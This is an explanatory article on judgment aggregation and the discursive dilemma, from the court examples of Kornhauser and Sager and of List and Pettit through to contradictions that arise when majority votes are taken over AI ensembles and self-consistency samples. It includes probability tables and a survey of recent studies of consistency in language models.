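# Judgment aggregation and the discursive dilemma in AI ensembles

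## Courts, committees and AI ensembles

Judgment aggregation is the study of how to combine group members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into one set of judgments for the group. Lawyers, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have all worked on it. The field grew out of the observation that a group voting by majority on each question separately can reach contradictory conclusions, even if each member's judgments are consistent. This can happen whether the voters are judges, board members or language models.

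The standard example is a court. Three judges hear a claim for breach of contract and have to settle whether the contract obliged the defendant not to do a certain action, whether the defendant did it, and whether the defendant is liable. In this simplified contract law, the defendant is liable if and only if the answer to both of the first two questions is yes. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, sets out the judges' views like this:

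| | Obligation | Action | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge applies the law correctly to the facts as that judge sees them. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the court votes directly on liability, and the defendant wins by two votes to one. Under the premise-based procedure, the court votes on the obligation and on the action, then deduces liability from the results. Both premises pass by two votes to one, so the defendant loses. The result depends on the voting procedure, even though no judge changes their opinion.

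The two majorities consist of different judges. Judges 1 and 2 believe there was an obligation, while Judges 1 and 3 believe the action took place. Only Judge 1, a minority of the three, believes both.

### From the courtroom to groups in general

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, two law professors at New York University, drew attention to the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* lists the French mathematician Poisson, in 1837, and the Italian lawyer Roberto Vacca, in 1921, as forerunners. Vacca is so obscure that Spector (2013), in *The forgotten Roberto Vacca*, had to rely on a nephew's recollections. Spector describes him as a Genoese lawyer interested in philosophy who apparently never held a university post.

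*Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986) uses the example of a criminal appeal. A convicted defendant asks for a reversal on two grounds: the confession was coerced, and the jury selection was discriminatory. The first judge accepts only the complaint about the confession, the second only the complaint about the jury, and the third neither. Each ground fails by two votes to one, so a court that votes issue by issue upholds the conviction. Yet two of the three judges think the trial was unfair and would have reversed the conviction if sitting alone. Either ground is enough for a reversal here, whereas liability in the contract dispute requires both premises. Kornhauser and Sager found the outcome unfair to the defendant, but they also saw some merit in voting by issue, which may help a court treat similar cases alike.

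In the same article, Kornhauser and Sager argued that a court will always be consistent if each of its judges is. By "consistent" they meant only that the court rules the same way whenever the same case comes back, which a majority of judges with fixed views will do. This narrower meaning explains why their claim seems at odds with later work. Kornhauser and Sager treated as a separate question whether all of a court's rulings could follow from a single set of principles, and they granted that a court might fail this test even if none of its judges did.

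Accounts of this history often contain small errors. List, for example, credits the contract case to the 1986 article. As Mongin (2012) points out in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, Kornhauser introduced the name "doctrinal paradox" in 1992, and the contract case became central only with Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*. In that article, they advised courts to face the paradox openly and take a "metavote" on which way of voting should decide the case.

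Philosophers then extended the problem beyond courts. Pettit (2001) renamed it in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*. He called it "discursive" because it can arise in any group that bases its judgments on reasons, with or without a legal doctrine, and a "dilemma" because the group must choose between two unsatisfactory options, which is not strictly a paradox. His example was an employee-owned firm whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution.

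A year later, List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, gave a more extreme version of the same example. The three workers now consider whether the danger is serious, whether the safety measure would work, and whether the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise and accepts the other two, so a majority accepts every premise. A group that reasons from those premises will give up the pay rise, although all three workers oppose doing so.

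List and Pettit also shifted attention from the clash between two procedures to the case of a group that votes on both the premises and the conclusion, and so commits itself to views that cannot all be true. In the strict sense, the discursive dilemma is this case, where consistent members produce inconsistent majority verdicts. Mongin insists on distinguishing it from the doctrinal paradox, which arises only where somebody has first sorted the questions into premises and a conclusion. He also objects that List and Pettit treat the legal rule as one more proposition for the judges to vote on, when the rule is supposed to structure their decision. The objection seems fair as a reading of what courts do. It weakens the general theory less, because one can hold the rule fixed and count any set of verdicts that breaks it as inconsistent. List handles the court case this way in his later review.

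### The basic terms

A proposition is a statement that a member can accept or reject, such as "the defendant did the action". Here *p* stands for the obligation, *q* for the action and *r* for liability. The agenda is the list of propositions up for judgment together with their negations, so the court's agenda has six entries: *p*, not-*p*, *q*, not-*q*, *r* and not-*r*.

A judgment set contains the propositions on the agenda that a member, or the group, accepts. Judge 2's judgment set is {*p*, not-*q*, not-*r*}. List and Pettit distinguish these all-or-nothing judgments from degrees of confidence, which have to be combined differently. They also point out that declining to accept a proposition is not the same as accepting its negation. A judge who has no view on whether the defendant did the action has neither *q* nor not-*q* in the set. Likewise, a language model's refusal to answer does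 not count as a "no".

A judgment set is complete if it contains one member of every pair of proposition and negation, and consistent if everything in it can be true together. For the court, a consistent set must also fit the rule that the defendant is liable if and only if both premises are true. Four of the eight complete judgment sets on this agenda are consistent: the three in the table and the one that rejects all three propositions.

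The profile is the list of all members' judgment sets, here the three judges' rows. An aggregation rule is a function that takes any profile and returns one judgment set for the group. With three judges and four permissible judgment sets each, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible profiles, and a rule has to give an answer for every one. Majority voting on each proposition gives a consistent answer for 58. It fails on the remaining six, which are the six ways of dealing out the three rows of the table among three judges. (Six in 64 is not an estimate of how often courts run into trouble, since nothing makes the 64 profiles equally likely.)

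Different rules do quite different things with the same three judges:

| Aggregation rule | The court's judgment set | Consistent? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on every proposition | *p*, *q*, not-*r* | no | yes |
| Premise-based procedure | *p*, *q*, *r* | yes | yes |
| Conclusion-based procedure | not-*r* | yes | no |
| Unanimity on every proposition | empty | yes | no |

The conclusion-based court avoids contradiction by taking no official view on the contract or the defendant's conduct. A court that demands unanimity also avoids contradiction, but it reaches no judgment at all here because no proposition on the agenda has the support of all three judges. Appointing one judge to decide for everybody would also give a consistent and complete result, but it would ignore the other two.

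### Four kinds of AI ensemble

Computer scientists had a related problem before language models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of conflicting sensor readings and conflicting databases, which a system has to merge into one consistent body of information. Language models' answers look much more like the judges' opinions, because they are in words, often include reasons, and address questions that bear on one another.

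An ensemble is a set of models, or of samples from one model, whose outputs are combined into one. Each model, agent or sample in it is a member. The simplest kind runs a single model many times. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A developer might give one model the contract file forty times and report the more common verdict, liable or not liable. This procedure is conclusion-based because it counts only the verdicts, even though each run may have worked through the obligation and the action to reach its verdict.

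A second kind is a panel of different models acting as judges. Suppose three models from three companies check a chatbot's draft replies to customers. Each model judges whether a reply is accurate, whether it complies with company policy, and whether it may be sent, which is allowed if and only if it is accurate and compliant. This has the same structure as the contract case. If a program tallies the votes on each question separately, the panel can find a reply both accurate and compliant but still refuse to send it.

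In the third kind of ensemble, the members debate before they vote. They each answer the question, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own over a few rounds. The debate may change the profile and may even remove all disagreement. If disagreement remains, the group still needs an aggregation rule and faces the same choice among rules as before. A committee is an ensemble of distinct agents that vote, debate or do both, so panels and debating groups are committees, but an ensemble of forty samples from one model is not.

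The fourth kind is a pipeline, in which specialised agents each answer part of a question. One agent reads the contract and decides whether the obligation existed. Another uses the emails and delivery records to decide whether the defendant did the action. A third derives the verdict from the two findings. This resembles the premise-based procedure with a single voter on each premise. If the last agent reasons correctly, the verdict will fit the findings, but no other agent checks either finding, so a mistake about the contract passes directly into the verdict. The members' judgment sets are also incomplete by design, since the agent that reads the contract makes no judgment about what the defendant did.

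Developers can nest these arrangements, for instance by taking a vote among several samples at each stage of a pipeline. Whoever writes the step that counts the votes chooses an aggregation rule, even if they don't think of it that way.

### The usual reason for voting

It isn't obvious why a vote should be a good way to find anything out. Kornhauser and Sager illustrate this by comparing two groups. When a parent lets three children choose between the cinema and miniature golf, the parent asks all of them because the aim is to follow their preferences. When the organisers of a horse race appoint three stewards to rule on whether one jockey improperly cut off another, they want the right answer. The stewards' opinions are useful only as a means to that answer, so the organisers need a reason to appoint three stewards rather than one.

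The usual reply is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing the correct answer, and that votes are independent, meaning that whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. Under these assumptions, among groups with an odd number of voters, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority decision than a smaller one, and the probability of a correct decision approaches certainty as the group grows.

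Kornhauser and Sager explain the Condorcet jury theorem with a bag of marbles, white for correct decisions and blue for incorrect ones, mixed in proportion to a judge's accuracy. Each judge's vote is one draw from the bag, and the marble goes back in before the next draw. If more than half the marbles are white, extra draws make a white majority more likely. With 70 per cent white marbles, one draw is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority of three draws about 78 per cent, and the majority of five about 84 per cent. When judges are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes a correct majority less likely. Three judges who are each right 40 per cent of the time produce a correct majority only about 35 per cent of the time.

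The requirement of equal ability matters least, and Kornhauser and Sager relax it to a condition on the judges' average accuracy. Independence is harder to achieve. It fails when members tend to make the same mistakes, as samples from one model may well do. A debate before the vote also puts it at risk, since the members are supposed to influence one another.

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem applies to only one question at a time. A court could satisfy them for the obligation, the action and liability, and would then have good reason to trust each majority in the table on its own. But the three majority verdicts cannot all be true, so at least one is wrong, and the theorem does not show which.

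## When majority verdicts contradict each other

In the discursive dilemma, the majority verdicts contradict each other, so anyone who understands how the questions are connected can detect the problem from the verdicts alone. A group can also be wrong without contradicting itself. If all three judges misread the contract and find an obligation that never existed, they may unanimously hold the defendant liable, and nobody could discover the mistake without going back to the contract.

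List (2002) points out in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* that the same profiles produce both the discursive dilemma and the doctrinal paradox on the court's agenda. If no proposition counts as a premise or a conclusion, only the discursive dilemma can arise.

A group may have this problem without noticing. If a court votes only on liability, its verdict has no other verdict to contradict, even when the judges' opinions follow the pattern in the table. The same is true of a program that collects forty answers from a model and counts only the final verdicts.

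List's review of the field gives an example that involves no legal rule. The members of a government consider whether they can afford a budget deficit (*p*), whether they should spend more on health care if they can afford one (if *p* then *q*), and whether they should spend more on health care (*q*).

| | *p* | if *p* then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of members | yes | yes | yes |
| One third of members | yes | no | no |
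| One third of members | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The last group accepts the conditional and rejects both of its parts. Its members think that the country can't afford a deficit, but that if it could, a deficit would justify more health spending. All three groups are consistent, but the government as a whole accepts *p*, accepts that *p* requires *q*, and rejects *q*. Unlike the judges in the contract case, who all accept the rule that links their questions, the members of this government disagree about the link itself, and their majority verdicts still conflict.

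### The exact condition

These agendas share a certain kind of conflict. A set of propositions is minimally inconsistent if they cannot all be true together, but dropping any one of them removes the conflict. The set {*p*, if *p* then *q*, not-*q*} is minimally inconsistent, as is any pair {*p*, not-*p*}. The set {*p* and *q*, not-*p*, not-*q*} is inconsistent but not minimally so, because dropping not-*p* still leaves "*p* and *q*" in conflict with not-*q*.

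Majority verdicts can be inconsistent if and only if the agenda has a minimally inconsistent subset of three or more propositions. (Groups of two and four are partial exceptions, explained below.)

Majority voting cannot accept two propositions that contradict each other, because any two majorities share a member. If more than half the group votes for each of two propositions, the votes add up to more than the number of members, so somebody voted for both. That person is consistent, so the two propositions can be true together. Any inconsistent set of verdicts can be reduced to a minimally inconsistent set by discarding propositions for as long as the remaining ones are still inconsistent. If all such minimal sets on the agenda are pairs, majority voting can never accept one, so its verdicts are always consistent.

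Majority verdicts can contradict each other even when every voter is consistent, because three majorities need not have any member in common. For example, three people might vote on a minimally inconsistent set of three propositions, which becomes consistent if any one proposition is dropped. If each person rejects a different proposition and accepts the other two, each person is consistent, but all three propositions pass by two votes to one. The same can happen with a larger minimally inconsistent set if everyone accepts the extra propositions and the group divides over the remaining three in the same way.

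Some small groups are exceptions. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) proves that majority verdicts never contradict each other in a group of two, or in a group of four if no minimally inconsistent set has more than three propositions. Each member, being consistent, must reject at least one proposition in an inconsistent set, so four members cast at least four "no" votes on it. But a proposition needs three of the four votes to win, so three winning propositions can have at most three "no" votes in total and therefore can't form an inconsistent set. In a group of two, a proposition wins only if both members accept it, so the verdicts can't conflict unless a member's own judgments do. However, even-numbered groups can tie, and a tied question has no majority verdict.

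Some connected agendas never produce contradictory majority verdicts, whatever the size of the group. Suppose a committee judges whether a project will cost more than £1 million, more than £2 million and more than £3 million. Any inconsistent set of answers must include two that contradict each other, such as "more than £2 million" and "not more than £1 million", so the majority verdicts will always be consistent. Majority verdicts on two unrelated questions are also consistent, but contradictions become possible if the committee votes on a third question, whether both answers are yes.

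### Condorcet's cycle

The best-known voting paradox is a special case. Condorcet noticed in the 18th century that majorities can rank options in a circle. Suppose one member ranks three options in the order *x*, *y*, *z*, another in the order *y*, *z*, *x*, and another in the order *z*, *x*, *y*. One can write each ranking as a set of judgments:

| | *x* is better than *y* | *y* is better than *z* | *z* is better than *x* |
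|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Member 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Member 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers another one. List fits this into judgment aggregation by treating the requirement that preferences form an order as a fixed background rule, much like the rule on liability. If *x* is better than *y* and *y* is better than *z*, then *z* cannot be better than *x*. Under that rule, the three winning comparisons are inconsistent together but any two are compatible, so they form a minimally inconsistent set. With only two options there is only one comparison, so no cycle can form. With more than three options the cycles can be longer, and Dietrich and List note that the largest minimally inconsistent set then has as many propositions as there are options.

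A cycle is a discursive dilemma but not a doctrinal paradox, because none of the three comparisons is a conclusion from the others in the way that liability is. A cycle could easily arise in an AI ensemble when three models compare three draft answers two at a time. Each model may rank the answers consistently, yet the majority verdicts may produce no winner.

### How often it happens

Most agendas that combine reasons with a decision meet the condition, so contradictions are usually possible. How often they occur depends on how opinions are spread across the group.

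List's probability model covers the agenda *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*". Each member judges consistently, accepting both premises with probability *a*, only *p* with probability *b*, only *q* with probability *c*, and neither with probability *d*. These probabilities are the same for every member, and the members judge independently. The group contradicts itself when more than half its members accept *p*, more than half accept *q*, and fewer than half accept both.

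With three members, majorities accept *p* and *q* separately but reject "*p* and *q*" only when one member accepts both, one accepts only *p*, and one accepts only *q*. Majorities for *p* and for *q* require at least four votes from three people, so at least one person must accept both. If two did, "*p* and *q*" would also pass. This is the court's profile, and it can be arranged among the members in six ways, so its probability is 6*abc*. If all four judgment sets are equally likely, that is 6/64, or about 9.4 per cent. The probability is highest, at about 22 per cent, when *a*, *b* and *c* are each one third.

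In larger groups, majority verdicts can contradict each other only if the group also has at least one member of each of these types. If nobody accepts only *q*, for example, then everyone who accepts *q* also accepts *p*, so a majority for *q* is a majority for both. List's review generalizes this point with a condition called value restriction, which requires every minimally inconsistent set to contain two propositions that no member accepts together. If a group meets this condition, its majority verdicts are consistent.

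As the group grows, the probability of a contradiction approaches certainty if all three of these inequalities hold:

*a* + *b* > 1/2, *a* + *c* > 1/2, and *a* < 1/2.

It approaches zero if at least one of them holds in reverse. The reason is the law of large numbers. The shares of members holding each judgment set settle down near *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the inequalities describe shares that produce a contradiction. List's calculations show how much small differences matter:

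| *a* (both) | *b* (only *p*) | *c* (only *q*) | *d* (neither) | 3 members | 31 members | 101 members | 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 9.4% | 24.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 11.3% | 49.8% | 71.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 11.8% | 51.8% | 58.0% | 73.7% |
| 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 12.2% | 44.2% | 42.0% | 26.3% |
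| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 13.2% | 28.4% | 15.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 21.6% | 91.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

Equal probabilities are the boundary case. Each premise is then as likely to pass as to fail, so both pass a quarter of the time. In a large group, "*p* and *q*" almost never passes, because only about a quarter of the members accept it. The exact spread of opinion makes only a modest difference for a panel of three, but for a few hundred voters it can almost completely determine whether the majority verdicts contradict each other.

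The spread of opinion depends in turn on how accurate the members are. Suppose *p* and *q* are both true, and each member has a 70 per cent chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the other. On average, 49 per cent of members will then accept both. A large enough group will almost certainly reach contradictory verdicts, because majorities will accept each premise but a narrow majority will reject "*p* and *q*". If members' accuracy on both premises is above the square root of one half, about 71 per cent, this risk disappears as the group grows. The threshold rises with the number of premises, to about 79 per cent for three, 87 per cent for five and 93 per cent for ten.

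If a premise is false and members are right more often than not, a large group will reject both that premise and the conjunction, so its verdicts will not conflict. A large panel of models that checks whether replies are accurate and comply with company policy would therefore contradict itself mostly on replies that should be sent.

*The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (List 2005), the published version of this work, concludes that the paradox is likely under plausible conditions. That seems right when there are many premises and members are moderately accurate. It is less convincing when there are two easy questions that each member gets right 95 per cent of the time. The accuracy results assume that a member's mistakes on different premises are unrelated. If members tend to get everything right or everything wrong, contradictions become rarer, and they never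 occur if each member is either right about both *p* and *q* or wrong about both.

Condorcet's cycles have the same logical structure but seem to be less common. With three members and all six rankings of three options equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible profiles produce a cycle, or 5.6 per cent. List finds that in large groups, even a slight tendency to favour the correct option drives the probability of a cycle to zero, whereas moderate accuracy on true premises drives the probability of a discursive dilemma to one. The real-world evidence is thin. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker found that in a 1990 Californian referendum, fewer than 6 per cent of sampled voters voted for the winning result on each of three environmental proposals. Nobody voted on the combination itself, so this was not a discursive dilemma, but a separate vote on it would presumably have failed and produced one.

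The risk of inconsistency also depends on what members combine. *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven, 2012) models agents who may leave questions open. An agent's theory is the set of possible worlds it has not ruled out, and the agent revises it by averaging it with the theories of agents who hold similar views. The chance that an agent's theory becomes inconsistent after one round is always below 2 per cent, and it shrinks as the group or the number of issues grows. A theory becomes inconsistent only if the averaging rules out every possible world, and each additional issue doubles the number of worlds. This safeguard is absent when members must vote yes or no on each proposition.

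### Diverse and polarised groups

*Inconsistent Belief Aggregation in Diverse and Polarised Groups* (Kopecky and Betz, 2024) simulated majority voting on a much larger agenda, with groups of 51 agents voting on 20 propositions. For each run, a program generated a network of arguments linking the propositions. Every agent had to take a position on all 20, and no agent could accept an argument's premises and reject its conclusion.

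The simulations varied how tightly the arguments constrained the agents. Without arguments, an agent could choose among 2²⁰ combinations of answers, or just over a million. The loosest networks left 4,096 combinations open, and the tightest left 16. Kopecky and Betz call this tightness inferential density, which is 0 when the arguments rule out nothing and 1 when they leave a single combination.

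In 10,798 runs they varied the diversity of the group. An algorithm sorted similar sets of beliefs into clusters, and the diversity score was one minus the sum of the squared shares of agents in each cluster. This is the probability that two agents picked at random, with replacement, come from different clusters. In another 10,722 runs they varied polarisation, measured by how unevenly the distances between agents were spread, where distance is the number of propositions on which two agents disagree. Polarisation is highest when the group splits into two internally unanimous camps that disagree on every proposition.

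The share of runs with consistent majority verdicts was as follows:

| Score | Consistent, by diversity | Consistent, by polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 95% | 92% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 82% | 28% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 44% | 30% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 29% | 79% |

Kopecky and Betz conclude that high diversity carries a serious risk of inconsistency and high polarisation does not. The results support this but don't show that polarisation is harmless in general. Groups in the two middle bands contradicted themselves about 70 per cent of the time, as often as the most diverse groups. One likely reason is that the program added agents at a set distance from somebody already in the group, and a medium distance probably scatters agents over many positions instead of gathering them into two loose camps.

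Clusters of opinion explain most of the pattern. When a large block of agents agrees on most of the agenda, its shared views become the majority verdicts on those propositions. These verdicts are consistent with one another because each agent in the block is consistent, so any contradiction must involve the remaining propositions. A group with little disagreement has one such block, and a sharply divided group has two, one of which must be larger when there are 51 agents. A very diverse group has many small clusters, so different majorities can form on different propositions. The effect does not require a majority to hold exactly the same opinion, which happened in only 2 per cent of the diversity runs and 15 per cent of the polarisation runs.

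The program that produced these percentages was designed to build groups across the full range of both scores, whereas most groups drawn at random would have had medium diversity and low polarisation. The agents also never abstained or changed their minds, and none was a language model. The results are therefore better evidence about which groups are at risk than about how often a given panel will contradict itself.

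Very diverse groups were more likely to reach inconsistent verdicts at the highest inferential density than at the lowest, and at the highest density a clear majority of them did. Each extra argument rules out some combinations of answers, both for the agents and for the group. When the votes of a scattered group produce a combination that no agent chose, that combination is less likely to be permitted if only 16 are allowed than if 4,096 are. Giving a divided panel more shared arguments can therefore make a contradiction more likely, unless the arguments also bring its members' views closer together.

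## Voting over a language model's sampled answers

The simplest AI ensemble is one model sampled many times, and developers usually combine the samples with a method called self-consistency. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as an improvement on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Models had usually generated a single chain of reasoning by taking the most likely next word at every step. Wang and colleagues let the model pick words partly at random, collected 40 chains for each question, and returned the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning.

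The method relies on the tendency of mistakes to scatter across different answers, while correct solutions reach the same one even when they take different routes. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. Weighting each vote by the average probability of the words in its chain of reasoning gave almost the same result, 74.1 per cent. The method only works if a program can tell when two answers are the same, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice letters better than essays.

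Plain voting is still the default. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) divided 128 samples into 16 groups and let internally split groups pass part of their vote to groups with similar reasoning. This method scored 42.2 per cent on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, compared with 40.7 per cent for a majority vote among the groups. The gain is real but small, and the method still decides each question separately.

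The name "self-consistency" can mislead because it refers to agreement among samples on a single question, not logical consistency among answers to several questions. A model's answer to each of three questions can be the same in all 40 samples, yet the three answers can contradict one another.

### One hundred readings of a contract

A program uses a propositionwise rule when it asks several linked questions about the same material and takes a separate vote on each. Such a rule decides each proposition using only the members' judgments on that proposition.

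Suppose a developer gives a model the contract file 100 times. Each time, the model judges whether the obligation existed (*p*), whether the defendant did the action (*q*), and whether both are true, which would make the defendant liable.

| Samples | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | yes | yes | yes |
| 25 | yes | no | no |
| 25 | no | yes | no |
| 10 | no | no | no |
| **Yes votes** | 65 | 65 | 40 |
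| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Every sample is consistent, but the majority verdicts are not. The frequencies behind them are perfectly respectable, however. As probabilities, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.40 are coherent, meaning that they obey the probability axioms. The probability that at least one premise is true is 0.65 + 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.90, which leaves 0.10 for neither, as in the table. Frequencies taken from consistent samples are always coherent, because they count the same 100 cases in different ways. (Probabilities from specialised agents that each handle a different question have no such guarantee.)

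*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) describes a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, and the table fits that description well. A program could report the three percentages without contradiction, but turning each one into a yes or a no produces a contradiction. A conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts, so its probability can fall below a cut-off of one half while theirs stay above it, as happens here.

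Because the proportions in the table satisfy all three of List's inequalities, the probability of a contradiction rises with the number of samples, from 15 per cent with three to about 98 per cent with 101. List assumes that members are independent and have identical probabilities. This is a strong assumption about people, but it holds for samples drawn separately from one model with one prompt.

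The developer could instead treat each sample's three answers as a single ballot and return the most common set. Here the set in the first row wins with 40 votes. If every sample is consistent, the winning set is too, because at least one sample produced it. But the winning set has the defendant liable, while 60 of the 100 samples do not, so an ordinary self-consistency vote on liability alone would return "not liable".

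A vote on whole sets can also overrule a majority on a premise. If 34 samples reject both premises, 33 accept both and 33 accept only *p*, the winning set rejects *p* even though 66 of the 100 samples accept it. A long agenda allows so many possible answer sets that 100 samples might all differ, leaving no meaningful winner.

### Where the contradictions come from

Voted answers may contradict each other because the individual samples contradict themselves, because the vote produced contradictory answers from consistent samples, or because the program asked each question in a separate context, so that no sample answered all of them. Only the second case is a discursive dilemma. The remedy depends on the cause, and a better aggregation rule won't repair samples that contradict themselves.

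Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models give more coherent probabilities when they can see their previous answers. They asked models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film reaching various review scores. They then looked for sets of bets that would guarantee a profit against those probabilities whatever happened, which exist only if the probabilities are incoherent. When they asked each question in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and axiom failed in more than half the scenarios. When they asked the questions in a single chat, failures fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4.

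Separate contexts also make the vote counts harder to interpret. Suppose the developer had used 300 separate runs, 100 for each question. Each run would have judged only one question, so there would be no complete judgment sets to combine. A reader could detect this from some counts but not others. If 80 of 100 consistent samples accept *p* and 80 accept *q*, at least 60 must accept both, so a count of 40 for "*p* and *q*" would be impossible. Counts of 65, 65 and 40 could come from 100 consistent samples, but they could also come from separate runs.

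*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that checking questions two at a time can miss an inconsistency. A model might answer that *p* and *q* have opposite truth values, that *q* and *r* do, and that *p* and *r* do. Any two of these claims are compatible, but the three cannot all be true.

Much of the recent evidence on contradictory answers does not involve voting. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and four reformulations of each, such as a double negation or a contrapositive. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 per cent of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 60.3 per cent. The reasoning model o4-mini got all five right for 96.9 per cent. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to 85.4 per cent but left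 the larger GPT-5.4 at 86.6 per cent. With more effort, the larger model improved on nested negations but did far worse on questions about "all" and "some", many of which it wrongly called undecidable.

A single model's answers can form a Condorcet cycle. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) had 12 models compare dates and places in pairs, then estimated the share of answers that would have to change for all of them to fit one order. For real dates and places, that share ranged from zero for the best models on some tasks to almost 90 per cent for the worst. A cycle in a panel's verdicts may therefore come from one of its members.

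The closest work on voted answers is by Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*. Their benchmark has 390 case files, each with five to eight linked questions, and one of the methods they compare is self-consistency applied to each question. They warn that this method can return answers that cannot all be true, because each question is voted on separately. They propose a logic solver that checks every new answer against the earlier ones and prompts the model to revise when they conflict. The solver raised the share of fully consistent answer sets from 56 to 94 per cent, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of voting. They also drew fresh samples for each question, so any contradiction among the voted answers could come from the separate contexts rather than from the voting.

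Nobody seems to have directly measured how often discursive dilemmas occur in votes over current models' answers. The experiment would not be difficult. Each sample would have to answer all the linked questions in one context, and researchers would check its answers for consistency before the votes were counted. They could then count how often consistent samples give contradictory majorities.

Existing records will often contain too little information to help. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) describes a similar problem with single questions, where a log of which samples were correct does not generally determine how accurate a vote would have been, because that also depends on which wrong answers matched. For linked questions, a log of vote totals is also not enough, so the developer has to keep each sample's whole judgment set.

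### Votes that take place during training

Even a single sampled answer may reflect a kind of vote. A language model learns to reproduce patterns in its training texts, so its confidence in a sentence might depend on how often those texts present the sentence as true. If so, training would resemble a propositionwise vote among the texts' authors, and the model could be inconsistent even if each author was consistent.

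Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, tested this by simulating 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author ranked some of 200 items and wrote texts using an artificial language whose sentences each place one item above or below another. Every author was consistent, but different authors' rankings could combine into a Condorcet cycle. Betz and Richardson trained a new language model on each society's 101,000 texts. They then hid the relation in a sentence and recorded the probability the model gave to each way of filling the gap.

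The models' confidence in a sentence was close to the share of authors who accepted it, provided that most authors had expressed a view on it. Some models violated as many as one in five of the transitivity constraints that Betz and Richardson checked. Models tended to violate more constraints when the vote shares in their society also violated more, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson attribute the models' inconsistency to discursive dilemmas because they have no other explanation for it. The correlation supports this explanation but accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation between models.

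Their test is also stricter than coherence requires. It takes three sentences that cannot all be true and counts a violation if the two lowest confidences add up to more than 1. Confidences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 fail, but they are coherent because they match the vote shares of a group in which half the members reject only the first sentence, 30 per cent reject only the second and 20 per cent reject only the third. Three sentences that all have majority support always fail the test, but so do sentences with confidences of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, even though a cut-off of one half would reject the first and leave no contradiction. One in five is therefore an upper limit on how often those models' yes-or-no verdicts would have been inconsistent.

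Betz and Richardson then had the models train on their own writing. At each of 600 steps, a model wrote texts that began from sentences it was confident in, and a program selected sentences from the highest-scoring texts as new training data. Among models trained on diverse societies of 15 authors who could express only some of their beliefs, violations fell from about 15 per cent to under 4 per cent. Further training on the original texts did not help nearly as much. Self-training probably worked because the models had learned to write out implications. A text that began from sentences the model was confident in sometimes reached a conclusion to which the model had given a low probability, and training on that conclusion raised the model's confidence in it.

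The artificial language makes the mechanism easy to see, but the results are hard to transfer to models trained on ordinary text. Betz and Richardson leave open whether contradictions in those models have the same origin, and whether self-training would remove them. Their artificial world also had no true ranking, so they could not test whether the more consistent models were more accurate. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when more consistent models might be more accurate. It treats several methods of self-improvement as searches for coherent answers, meaning answers that predict one another well, and argues that such a search improves accuracy if the original model already approximates the source of the correct answers.

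### What agreement among samples can hide

As the number of samples grows, a vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared single samples with votes over 64 samples on a set of very hard science questions. For two small models, voting reduced the chance of a correct answer on 56.6 and 65.7 per cent of the problems. Overall accuracy did not necessarily fall, because large gains on a few problems can outweigh small losses on many.

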